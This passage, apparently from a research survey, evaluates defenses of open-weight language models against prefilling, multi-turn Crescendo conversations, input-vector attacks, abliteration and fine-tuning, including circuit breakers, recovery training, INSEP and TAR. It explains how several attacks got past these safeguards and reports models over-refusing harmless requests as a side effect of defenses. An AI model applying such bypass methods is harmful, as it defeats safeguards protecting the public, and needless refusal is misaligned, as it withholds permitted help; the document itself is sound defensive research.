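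The distinction also matters when an attacker tries repeatedly. An answer that breaks off after a few useful sentences may count as safe, but an attacker could use those sentences in the next prefill. Gibberish is easy to recognize, so a program could automatically discard failed answers and try new openings. A test with one prefill and one answer per request doesn't measure either risk.

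## How circuit breakers fared when others tested them

Gray Swan, the company behind circuit breakers, released its code and models, so other researchers could attack the models directly or apply the method to new ones. In their tests, representation rerouting (RR) stopped plain prefilling on some models and made no difference on others. It was less effective against other kinds of opening and long conversations, and it failed against attackers who made full use of their access to the model's internals.

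### Plain prefilling on eight models

Brugere and colleagues ran the broadest comparison while testing INSEP, their own defense against abliteration. They trained RR, INSEP and five other defenses on eight chat models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, repeating the training three times for each model. They then attacked the trained models with prefilling and with four methods that edit the weights to remove refusal. Some prefills are written as agreements to help and end with a colon and a line break, much like the one Zou and colleagues used. Others present the request as a title, so the model continues as if it were writing a document on that subject.

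The team reports a harm score instead of a success rate. A classifier rates each answer from 0 to 1, and the score is the average of those ratings. A score of 0.1 could mean that one answer in ten was fully harmful and the rest were harmless, or that every answer was slightly harmful.

They also had a chat model judge the quality of the answers. Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, free of gibberish and endless repetition. Directness is the share that address the question. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but harmful-looking requests that the model declines.

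The table shows the harm score under prefilling for the undefended models and for those trained with RR or latent adversarial training (LAT). LAT trains a model to behave safely while an adversary disturbs its internal activations.

| Model | Undefended | RR | Coherence with RR | LAT | Over-refusal with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.448 | 0.117 | 90.6% | 0.002 | 86.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.289 | 0.276 | 99.5% | 0.001 | 11.9% |
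| Gemma 2 2B | 0.090 | 0.089 | 100% | 0.002 | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.773 | 0.010 | 62.1% | 0.008 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.101 | 0.098 | 99.0% | 0.002 | 8.1% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.442 | 0.157 | 67.3% | 0.001 | 11.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.090 | 0.064 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 16.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.475 | 0.475 | 99.8% | 0.003 | 10.0% |

On average, RR cut the harm score by about half, from 0.339 to 0.161. But three models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 13B, account for nearly all of that reduction. On four others, RR made almost no difference.

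Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 had little room to improve. They scored only about 0.1 without any defense, because these simple prefills rarely worked on them. Qwen3 14B had more room to improve, but it scored 0.475 both with and without RR.

### Why the original result was so much better

Zou and colleagues had reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.3% under prefilling for Llama 3 8B with RR. The two results don't contradict each other, because Brugere and colleagues did not test that model. They retrained every defense instead of using published copies. They also used different harmful requests and averaged scores rather than counting successes.

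Differences in requests and scoring make it hard to compare 3.3% with 0.098, but they don't explain why Qwen2.5 7B did equally badly with and without RR in the same test. The training settings are a more likely reason. The benchmark ran RR at its published settings, which Zou and colleagues had used for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Those settings target layers 10 and 20, so they can't be used unchanged on Llama 3.2 1B, which has only 16 layers. The benchmark team did adjust the learning rate of one competing defense for two of the models, because its published rate was too low for the kind of training they used.

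The four models that RR failed to protect also scored close to their undefended versions on most other measures. On Qwen2.5 7B, for example, the harm score after ordinary abliteration was 0.797 with RR and 0.801 without it, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 78.5% with RR and 78.2% without it. The training had probably barely changed these models.

A search for better settings supports this explanation. Brugere and colleagues trained 100 RR variants of Qwen2.5 7B, varying the rerouting strength, target layers, adapter size and learning rate, and report three of the best. One had a harm score of 0.013 under prefilling, and 96% of its answers were coherent. The other two had harm scores of 0.104 and 0.106, no better than the undefended model.

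RR can therefore protect Qwen2.5 7B, but a developer who used the published settings would have released a model with no added protection. The 0.013 score is probably a little too low, because the search rewarded low prefill scores and the team trained each variant only once.

The two studies are most comparable on Mistral 7B, where RR blocked nearly all prefilling attacks in both. Their results differ on the drawbacks of RR.

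### Low harm from a damaged model

Mistral with RR ranked among the safest models in the benchmark by harm score alone, but only 62% of its answers were coherent, compared with nearly all of the undefended model's. It also refused 25% of harmless requests, up from 5.5% without RR.

To correct for this, the benchmark combines harm with quality in a composite score:

$$C=(1-\bar h)\times\min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1-\text{over-refusal})\times\min\!\left(1,\frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_0}\right).$$

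Here $\bar h$ is the average harm score over the five attacks, and $\text{MMLU}_0$ is the undefended model's accuracy. Taking the minimum in the second factor prevents a defense from making up for gibberish by refusing less often. For Mistral with RR,

$$C=(1-0.011)\times 0.621\times\frac{0.609}{0.642}\approx 0.58.$$

The undefended Mistral scores $(1-0.734)\times 0.945\approx 0.25$. By this measure the damaged model is better than the original, though how much incoherence matters depends on the user. Someone who wants a writing assistant would have little use for a model that gives incoherent answers more than a third of the time.

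Zou and colleagues had found almost no loss of quality on Mistral, possibly because they used different requests. RR may misfire on harmless requests that sound harmful and turn those answers into gibberish too. A test with everyday questions would rarely reveal this, and MMLU would not either, because the model only has to choose among four answers.

LAT had the lowest average score under prefilling of any defense in the benchmark, at 0.003, but a model can also score low by refusing nearly everything. Llama 3.2 1B with LAT refused 87% of harmless requests, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 47% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%.

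LAT had milder side effects on Mistral, where it reduced the harm score to 0.008 and left coherence intact, with over-refusal at 6.1%. On that model it was clearly a better defense against prefilling than RR. The weight edits still worked against it, with a harm score of 0.713 after ordinary abliteration. Repeated training runs with LAT also gave very different results on some models, so a developer would have to test each finished model.

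The quality scores contain errors. In a check of 500 answers that a model trained with INSEP gave to harmful requests, the judge classified 37 harmful answers as refusals. Small differences in over-refusal therefore mean little, but the fall in coherence from nearly 100% to 62% is too large to be explained by occasional judging errors.

### Harmless requests to the released Llama 3 model

The Llama 3 model that Gray Swan released also refused more harmless requests. In 2024, a few days after the release, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post by the research group Confirm Labs, tested the model on OR-Bench, a large set of harmless requests designed to trigger mistaken refusals. RR raised the refusal rate from 4% to 38.5%.

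Zou and colleagues had reported that refusals rose from 2.2% to only 6.2% on real conversations from WildChat. Both findings seem correct. When a Confirm Labs researcher repeated the WildChat test on 200 requests, Llama 3 refused 5.5% and the RR version 9%. Claude 3 Opus refused 20% of the same requests. Most people's questions don't resemble harmful ones, so RR affects few of them.

The researcher thought that RR had made the model react to words such as "illegal" instead of judging the whole request. For example, the model refused to help someone who had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted treatment without breaking the law. A commenter on the post replied that this could not be the whole explanation, because the model also refused harmful requests translated into French and veiled threats that contained no such words.

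Another commenter saw little harm in refusing strangely worded requests, such as one asking for help installing Python without any illicit activity. The researcher answered that refusing more often is the easiest way to block more attacks. If RR made the model refuse more requests in general, that alone may explain some of its improvement against attacks.

This is a fair criticism of RR's results on attacks where the model generates its own opening. It applies less to prefilling, where the attacker writes the opening and being more likely to refuse from the first word doesn't help. Most of RR's effect against prefilling must come from a change in how the model continues an answer.

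### Openings that skip the agreement

Several attacks in the original evaluation, including GCG, search for added text that makes the model begin its own reply by agreeing to help. Confirm Labs used the same method but aimed for a reply that starts with the first item of a numbered list, without agreeing first. They found the released RR model "moderately vulnerable".

An attacker with the weights can prefill such an opening directly instead of searching for text that leads the model to it. But the two attacks aren't equivalent, because the text GCG adds stays in the prompt and may keep influencing the model after the opening, while a plain prefill includes no such text. The experiment therefore suggests an opening worth testing as a prefill, but doesn't show how often it would work.

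One commenter objected that Confirm Labs had chosen the opening for a single request and tested it on the same request, which couldn't show how often the method works. The researcher replied that finding an opening that worked had been easy, since it was only the fourth one tried. A third participant argued that a single success is informative because a security test is about the worst case.

The critic wanted to know how much harder RR makes an attacker's work, and would consider it a very strong result if RR forced an attacker to run GCG four times as often for each success. The critic also warned that attacks that appear to succeed often fail on tasks that require detailed knowledge.

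Both sides have a point, since one successful attack shows that a gap exists but not how large it is. The argument about effort is weaker for prefilling than for GCG, though, because a GCG search is slow enough that quadrupling it matters, while an attacker can generate four prefills in seconds.

The commenters also disagreed about whether developers could close this gap by training on more openings. The critic thought this would be a natural and easy addition. The Confirm Labs researcher doubted it, because there are so many possible openings and no model had come close to resisting them all.

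Another participant pointed out that someone had jailbroken Cygnet in three hours, despite its near-perfect scores in the original tests. One jailbreak isn't enough to estimate how often attacks succeed, but it shows that a 0% attack success rate on a benchmark applies only to the attacks in that benchmark.

Prefills also differ in length. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested harmful prefills of up to 2,500 tokens and found that existing defenses weakened as the prefill grew. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell to roughly 0% to 15%. RR could in principle do better than a defense that relies on refusal, because a longer harmful prefill gives it more content to react to. But a test that counts refusals would not show this, because an RR model often breaks off into gibberish without refusing.

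### Long conversations

RR depends on harmful answers having similar representations however an attacker obtains them. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* that this does not hold for the Crescendo attack. In Crescendo, the attacker starts with innocent questions, perhaps about the history of a war, and moves toward the harmful request over several turns, building on the model's own answers.

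The team at Microsoft chose ten harmful goals that both the original Llama 3 8B and the released RR version refused when asked directly. For each goal, an attacking model held 20 conversations with each version, with up to ten turns per conversation. The attacking model could go back and try a different question up to ten times. A scoring model rated 54.2% of the conversations with the RR version as successful, slightly fewer than with the original.

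The scoring model's judgments of success did not always match the researchers', so they conducted five conversations manually for a closer analysis and checked that each ended in a harmful answer. All five worked on the RR model.

They then examined how the RR model represented the final answer in each conversation at layer 20, one of the two layers that RR targets. They trained a probe to distinguish tokens from the harmful answers used in RR's training from tokens in the harmless examples. The probe was 99.9% accurate on held-out examples.

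How the probe classified the final answer depended on the text before it. When the harmful request came directly before the answer, the representations moved toward the harmful examples. When the whole conversation came before it, the probe classified the same answer as mostly harmless. Adding just one earlier turn to the last one usually caused a sharp drop in the share of tokens that the probe flagged. The exception was a conversation about firearms, which may have been unlike anything in RR's training data.

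A circuit breaker responds to a model's representations rather than to words, so the same sentence can trigger it in one context and not in another. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no single question in the conversation is explicitly harmful enough to move the model's representations out of the harmless region. By the last turn, the model has all the context it needs to give a harmful answer but still represents that answer as harmless.

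The detailed analysis covers only five conversations. The probe was trained on single exchanges, so it might label the end of a long conversation harmless partly because the format is unfamiliar. However the probe's results are interpreted, the circuit breaker did not stop the model from giving the harmful answers.

The team also put each conversation, including the model's earlier answers, into a single user message. The probe gave nearly the same results, and the attack generally still worked. Role markers evidently made almost no difference to how the models represented the answer.

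The researchers do not consider this version practical, because the attacker has to write the model's side of the conversation. But a prefilling attacker already writes part of it, and anyone who runs the weights can write the earlier answers too. An attacker could also save a conversation that worked on the original Llama 3 and give it to the RR model. Tests that put a prefill directly after a harmful request do not cover this case.

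### Full access to the internals

Zou and colleagues had reported that directly adjusting the model's input vectors succeeded as an attack 9.6% of the time on Llama 3 with RR and 15.7% of the time on Mistral with RR.

In July 2024, other researchers repeated the test on the released models with three simple changes to the attack. One change replaced the method for choosing step sizes, because the original attack was very sensitive to them. Without further tuning, the attack success rate rose to 100% on both models.

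The result shows that the attack in the first evaluation was too weak to support a claim of robustness. It does not show that RR is weaker than other defenses, because the improved attack succeeded just as completely against the other models tested.

This matters more for open weights than for a hosted model. A hosted service accepts text, so its customers have no way to supply altered vectors, and the 100% figure has little bearing on them. For a model that people have downloaded, the attack is a realistic one. Any measured success rate is also only a lower bound on what the best attack could achieve:

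$$\max_{A}\ \mathrm{ASR}(A)\ \ge\ \mathrm{ASR}(A_{\text{tested}}).$$

The developer of an open-weight model has to estimate the left-hand side before release, but anyone with a copy can keep looking for better attacks afterwards.

Confirm Labs found another weakness by making a copy of the model more willing to comply, then searching for prompt text that makes the released model's activations resemble the copy's. The attack requires no change to the released model. It broke the RR model easily, even when the text also had to read fluently.

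A commenter asked why an attacker would not just use the compliant copy. The researcher agreed that fine-tuning is enough for someone who only wants unrestricted answers from an open-weight model. The search is more useful for studying how models fail and for finding prompts.

In their benchmark, Brugere and colleagues also tested the effect of editing the weights. Their best RR version of Qwen2.5 7B gave almost no harmful answers under prefilling, scoring 0.013. After ordinary abliteration, the same model scored 0.824, slightly worse than the undefended model's 0.801. Good protection against prefilling is therefore weak evidence of protection against someone who alters the model.

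RR resisted some weight edits on Llama 3.2 1B. Three attacks that located the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt produced harm scores of 0.10 to 0.14, compared with 0.45 to 0.79 without a defense. But a small improvement to the attacks, selecting from the last five tokens instead of always using the last one, removed nearly all of the protection. The most harmful attack then scored 0.776 with RR and 0.795 without it.

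## Training models to refuse after a compliant opening

The most direct defense against prefilling is to train a model on answers that begin by complying and then refuse. For example, a developer who wants a model never to give bread recipes could pair a request for one with the answer "Step 1: Mix the flour with I can't help with that." Ordinary refusal training includes almost no examples like this.

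### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues call these safety recovery examples. They build each one from a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The training program keeps the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and puts the refusal directly after them, even if that cuts off a sentence. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise the program picks $k$ at random from 1 to 100.

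The team had no access to Meta's training pipeline, so they started with the finished Llama 2 7B chat model and trained it further on 256 sets of request, answer and refusal. They mixed in harmless instructions $x'$ from a public dataset called Alpaca, with answers $y'$ that the original model had written. The training minimizes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln P(r\mid x,h_{1:k})\right]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln P(y'\mid x')\right].$$

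The first part is small when the model is likely to refuse after the harmful opening. The second is small when the model still answers harmless instructions as it did before. With $\alpha=0.2$, the second part has four times the weight of the first.

The model learns to predict only the refusal, so it doesn't learn to write the harmful opening. Making the refusal more likely also makes the model less likely to continue the opening, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case that ordinary refusal training allows, in which a model never writes the first token of a harmful answer but always completes the answer if someone else supplies that token. Recovery examples penalize such a model heavily.

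The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after this training.

| Length of prefill | Original Llama 2 7B | With recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Recovery training also helped against attacks that don't use prefills. GCG's success rate on the same requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The success rate of an attack that samples answers while varying temperature and similar settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%.

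The training only slightly reduced the model's measured performance on everyday instructions. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

### Longer openings and later fine-tuning

All four prefill lengths in the table are within the range used in training. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested a recovery-trained version of Gemma 2 9B with 500-token prefills, taken from harmful answers by a model that the team had fine-tuned to comply. The original Gemma refused at most 1.3% of the time, while the recovery-trained version refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests.

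Recovery training can therefore have some effect far beyond 100 tokens, but about half the time the model didn't refuse. The test checked only the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so it would have missed a later refusal. Lyu and colleagues found a similar decline when they trained on 50-token openings and tested on 100-token ones.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* measured the effect of its staged training only over the first 128 tokens of an answer, so it can't show what would happen with much longer prefills.

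Further training on harmless data can undo the protection. Fine-tuning the recovery-trained Gemma on Alpaca for only 50 steps cut its refusal rate after a 100-token prefill from 90% to about 10%. Many people fine-tune open-weight models for their own products, and they could remove safeguards this way without intending to.

Qi and colleagues found that their recovery-trained Llama 2 lost less of its safety than the original when they fine-tuned it on harmless data. The two studies used different models, and a model can also keep refusing ordinary harmful requests after it has lost the ability to recover from a prefill. That ability may be especially fragile because answers in ordinary training data continue as they began.

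### Training on a varied pool of openings

Brugere and colleagues include prefill training in INSEP, their defense against abliteration. INSEP's main loss makes a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction that abliteration removes. Three more terms preserve refusals of harmful requests, preserve answers to harmless ones, and train the model to refuse after a compliant opening $\hat{y}$. The last is the average of

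$$-\ln P(r\mid x,\hat{y}),$$

where $r$ is the refusal that the original model gave to request $x$. For every request at every step, the program draws a new opening from a pool of 86. They include formal and terse agreements, headings, numbered steps and the start of code blocks. These are generic phrases, whereas Qi and colleagues used the beginnings of actual harmful answers.

The test openings are not in the training pool, so a model can't do well just by memorizing its phrases. On Qwen2.5 7B, INSEP had a harm score of 0.022 under prefilling, compared with 0.101 for the undefended model.

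To measure the prefill term's contribution, the team retrained INSEP without it and got a score of 0.062, so about half of the improvement comes from that term. When they kept the prefill term and removed the main loss, the score was 0.010. Prefill training therefore works without the main loss, and the protection against abliteration may slightly weaken it, though differences this small are uncertain.

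The prefill term also helped against abliteration. After ordinary abliteration, the harm score was 0.052 with the term and 0.270 without it.

Qwen2.5 7B already resisted these simple prefills fairly well, so the other models provide a better test. INSEP reduced the average score across all eight models from 0.339 to 0.036. Llama 3.2 1B's score fell from 0.448 to 0.015. Mistral 7B's fell from 0.773 to 0.231, but it remained the most vulnerable.

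Adding prefill examples does not always make a model safer than it was originally, evidently because the rest of a defense's training can increase its vulnerability to prefilling by more than those examples reduce it. ReFAT, a defense that trains a model to refuse even without its refusal direction, raised the prefilling score on Qwen2.5 7B to 0.532. Adding INSEP's prefill term lowered the score to 0.199, still about twice the undefended model's. ART, another defense against abliteration, already trains on harmful openings and scored 0.302.

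The test openings were new to the model but fairly similar to those in training. None imitated an internal system message, the kind of opening that worked best for Struppek and colleagues, so INSEP's low scores may not hold for less familiar openings.

### Giving a model several ways to refuse

A model might also resist prefills without being trained on them. Removing a single direction from a model's activations is often enough to stop it refusing, and Coalson and Hong (2026) found in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that six different prompt attacks all weakened this direction. Their method trains a model to refuse in several independent ways, so that an attack that disables one leaves others working.

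Training takes ten rounds. In each round, the program searches for a direction that the model currently needs in order to refuse. It then removes this direction, and all those from earlier rounds, from the model's activations on harmful requests, and trains the model to refuse anyway. If $a$ is an activation vector and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far, the model continues with

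$$a'=a-QQ^{\top}a.$$

For example, removing the direction $(1,0)$ from $(3,4)$ leaves $(0,4)$. The model can no longer use the old directions, so it has to learn another way to refuse. On harmless requests, the program does not change the activations and trains the model to keep its predictions close to the original ones.

This worked as intended on Llama 3 8B. Even with all ten directions removed, the model gave harmful answers to only 1% of harmful requests. The six prompt attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on average, the lowest rate among the five models.

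Coalson and Hong tested prefilling by supplying the first 5 to 25 tokens of a sentence that agreed to the request. Across the five models, the average attack success rate fell from 49.6% before training to 21.7% after it. After training, the rate was at most 5.5% on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, but still between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama 3 8B. Without Llama 3 8B, the average after training would be about 6%.

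The exception suggests that having several ways of refusing helps little if they all act at the start of the answer. Every refusal in the training data began at the first word, so the training never required the model to refuse later. This account doesn't explain why the Gemma and Qwen models did learn to resist prefills. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need explicit training against prefills.

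Recovery training seems to have the opposite weakness. Coalson and Hong tested a recovery-trained Gemma 2 9B against FlipAttack, which scrambles the word order of a request and tells the model how to restore it. The attack succeeded 82% of the time, the same rate as on the original model. The attack reduced activation along the refusal direction by 96%. Restoring that activation stopped the attack completely, while a random change of the same size left the success rate at 80%. So a model can learn to refuse later in an answer and still depend on a single direction to do it.

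The two kinds of training could complement each other. The DeepRefusal defense already combines prefill examples with removal of the refusal direction at random layers. It did well against the prompt attacks, which had an average success rate of 1.8% on Llama 3 8B, but Coalson and Hong did not include it in their prefilling test, which compared only their own models with the originals.

### Costs for harmless requests

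Coalson and Hong also found a drawback of recovery training that did not show up on AlpacaEval. They sent each model 50 requests from XSTest that sound harmful but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. They also scored conversations on MT-Bench, this time on a scale of 0 to 10.

| Model | XSTest requests answered: original | With recovery training | MT-Bench: original | With recovery training |
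|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72% | 30% | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 26% | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 40% | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94% | 98% | 7.0 | 4.8 |

With only 50 requests, the margin of error can reach 14 percentage points, but the drops on the first three models are much larger. All five models still answered at least 95% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Over-refusal therefore mainly affects people whose harmless questions sound dangerous, as it does with circuit breakers. *Any-Depth Alignment* found no increase in over-refusal on Gemma 2 9B.

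Some of this over-refusal may be avoidable. Llama 3 8B trained with Coalson and Hong's method answered 92% of the XSTest requests, though the training data included 200 other XSTest requests. Qi and colleagues' recovery training used only ordinary instructions as harmless examples, so adding harmless requests that sound harmful might close much of the gap. Some of the over-refusal could also come from the training settings. Coalson and Hong used the recommended settings wherever no official trained model was available, and those settings may not have suited every model.

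With INSEP, over-refusal rose from 5.1% to 6.4% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 10% to 22% on Phi-4. Removing the prefill term changed the Qwen2.5 7B rate by less than one percentage point. On Phi-4, the prefill term was only one part of the training that caused the increase.

Recovery training might also interfere with legitimate prefills, such as the start of a code block or a numbered list. INSEP's pool contains both kinds of opening, and a refusal follows the opening in every prefill example. A model could learn to refuse after these openings regardless of the request.

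The harmless examples in training provide some protection because they give the model practice in continuing harmless text. But the original model wrote those answers, and they may look quite different from a developer's opening brace or a character's name in brackets. It would be safer to put the same openings before harmless answers too, so that the model has to consider the request.

AlpacaEval, XSTest and MT-Bench can't detect this problem because the model writes its own opening in all three. A developer could test for it by adding common formatting prefills to harmless requests and comparing the model's answers before and after training. Without such a test, a low over-refusal rate is only weak evidence that the model will work well in products that use prefills.

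### Retracting an answer or checking it midway

Recovery training teaches the model to follow a harmful opening with a refusal in the same answer. Backtracking instead teaches the model to produce a special reset token when its answer has become harmful, and then to start again. The software deletes everything before the reset token and shows only the new answer. On a server, the user therefore sees a clean refusal instead of one that begins mid-sentence.

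A user running the model on a home computer decides whether to delete the text before the reset token. They can read that text, or set the token's probability to zero so that the model never produces it. An ordinary refusal is harder to block this way because a model can word it in many ways.

*Any-Depth Alignment* proposes two defenses that leave the model's weights unchanged. In the first, the software pauses the answer at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy. It ends the copy with the markers that normally open an assistant's turn, then lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original answer.

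This method uses shallow safety alignment, because the markers return the model to the position where refusal training has the most effect. On Gemma 2 9B with 500-token prefills, it produced refusals 79% to 94% of the time, compared with 47% to 61% for recovery training. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%. It worked less well on models with weaker refusal training, including a DeepSeek model.

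The second defense adds the same markers but runs a simple classifier on the model's activations at those points, so the model doesn't have to write anything. On Gemma 2 9B, it stopped at least 99.7% of the 500-token prefills and wrongly flagged 0.4% of XSTest requests. Each check took about 25 milliseconds. The defense was also much more durable than recovery training, still stopping over 99% of 100-token prefills after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless data.

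These results are much better than those of recovery training on the same model, but both defenses need software that inserts the markers and acts on the result. The researchers acknowledge that someone who runs the model can disable the checks, and they recommend the method mainly for servers.

| Method | What the weights contain | What the software has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | A tendency to refuse after harmful openings | Nothing extra |
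| INSEP's prefill term | A tendency to refuse after compliant openings | Nothing extra |
| Fail-closed alignment | Several ways to refuse | Nothing extra |
| Backtracking | A tendency to produce a reset token | Allow the token and delete the text before it |
| Any-depth alignment | Only the original refusal training | Insert markers and stop the answer if a check fails |

A developer could try to move the checks into the weights by training the model to write the markers itself every 100 tokens. But the software picks each token, so a user could block the markers just as easily as a reset token.

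## What safeguards stored in the weights cannot enforce

Even if a developer trained a model to refuse harmful requests after any prefill, people who downloaded it could still get harmful answers in other ways, because they would control both the weights that produce the refusals and the software that runs them. The value of a perfect defense against prefilling therefore depends on how hard those other methods are to use, and for whom.

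### Other ways around a refusal

Fine-tuning is the most powerful alternative. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested it at OpenAI on the company's own gpt-oss-120b. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until its refusal rate was close to zero. With mild adjustments to the training, the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA.

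Abliteration finds the refusal direction by comparing a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, then removes that direction from the weights. Brugere and colleagues point out that a small set of requests is enough and that open-source tools automate the edit.

A user can also alter the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. One such attack, which adjusts the input vectors, succeeded every time against the released circuit-breaker models.

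| Route | What the user changes | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | The start of the answer | Software that accepts a prefill |
| Resampling | Nothing, except the number of tries | Computing time |
| Removing filters | The software around the model | Control of that software |
| Altering activations | The model's internal state as it runs | Specialized software and some expertise |
| Abliteration | The weights, by a direct edit | Example requests and a tool, or a ready-made copy |
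| Fine-tuning | The weights, by further training | Training data and more hardware, or a ready-made copy |

Most research on protecting open-weight models has focused on fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls this focus incomplete, because people who host a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources.

### Why the cheapest route sets the limit

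Let $c_i$ be the effort that route $i$ costs a particular person, and let $R$ be the set of routes that this person can use and that give good enough answers. The effort they need is

$$C=\min_{i\in R} c_i.$$

Suppose prefilling takes one minute, downloading an abliterated copy takes 20 minutes, and fine-tuning takes two days. A perfect defense against prefilling raises $C$ from one minute to 20. If the developer also makes fine-tuning impossible, $C$ stays at 20 minutes, because downloading the abliterated copy was already faster than fine-tuning.

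Once one person has altered the weights and shared them, everyone else can download the result. FAR.AI didn't need to edit any models for its comparison between prefilling and abliteration, because altered copies of all three models were already public. Even if a safeguard takes an expert a month to remove, it protects against other people only until an expert publishes the altered weights.

However, some people can't use every route. Customers of a company that hosts an open-weight model can't edit its weights, but many such services accept prefills. For these customers, a model that resists prefilling closes what may be the easiest route. The same is true for someone who uses a desktop program with its standard settings and doesn't know how to install different weights.

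The attack also has to leave the model capable enough for the task. When FAR.AI's researchers suppressed gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the model got worse at mathematics. Abliteration often reduces capability less. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, only from 68% to 67%.

Even a small obstacle can deter someone acting on impulse, but it matters much less to someone who has been planning for months, and the most serious harms probably require that kind of persistence. The argument about the easiest route is therefore stronger for determined attackers than for casual users.

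### Making safeguards harder to remove

A tamper-resistant safeguard survives attempts to change the model's weights, or at least makes removing the safeguard take more effort. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which first suppresses dangerous knowledge in a model and then trains the model against simulated attackers.

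In each round, the program makes a copy of the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful material for 64 steps. It measures how far the attack got, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. With $\theta$ for the weights, the training minimizes

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

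The first loss is low when the attacked copy remains safe, and the second is low when the model keeps its other abilities.

The researchers tried measuring safety by how badly the attacked copy predicted harmful text. The model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, and the attack then recovered. They got better results by rewarding high entropy, so that the attacked copy's next-token predictions stayed uncertain throughout the simulated attack.

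They tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The main measure was accuracy on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge. The questions are proxies and don't ask for the dangerous details. The table gives the biosecurity results and includes RMU, an earlier method for suppressing knowledge.

| Model | Biosecurity accuracy before attacks | Average after attacks | Accuracy on other subjects, before attacks |
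|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed but little of what TAR had suppressed. But TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by about 13 percentage points.

TAR did much less to protect refusals. Across five fine-tuning attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3 8B. The average was 84.8% with representation rerouting (RR), the circuit-breaker method, which left the model less safe than ordinary Llama 3 after the same attacks.

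### Repeating the same attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the fine-tuning attacks that TAR's developers had tested, using a released model. They kept the original code and settings but ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. TAR's developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded. In the new runs, each attack's best result was above 60% accuracy on the biosecurity questions, close to the undefended model's accuracy.

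The original figures fell within the range of the new runs, so they were not wrong. But a determined attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so the average is a poor guide to what they could achieve. Qi and colleagues found the same problem with RepNoise, another defense against fine-tuning.

They also looked at why some attacks on TAR failed. The first steps of fine-tuning produced enormous updates that seemed to wreck the model. More stable training avoided this and recovered the knowledge more reliably. Part of TAR's protection therefore came from disrupting the start of fine-tuning, although its developers had designed it to disrupt the whole attack.

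An earlier release of TAR could be bypassed without fine-tuning. It scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format, but more than 45% when the researchers added Llama 3's chat template and read the full answers. The developers traced a fault in that version to biology text in the data meant to preserve other abilities, and removed that text. The new version no longer had this weakness, but it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama 3.

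Qi and colleagues suggest making narrower claims, as safe manufacturers do. A safe with a TL-15 rating withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable rating for a model would specify the attacks, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Such a rating would still be less informative than one for a safe, because an attack that works on one copy of a model works on every copy, while a burglar has to open each safe separately.

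### Attacks that avoid fine-tuning

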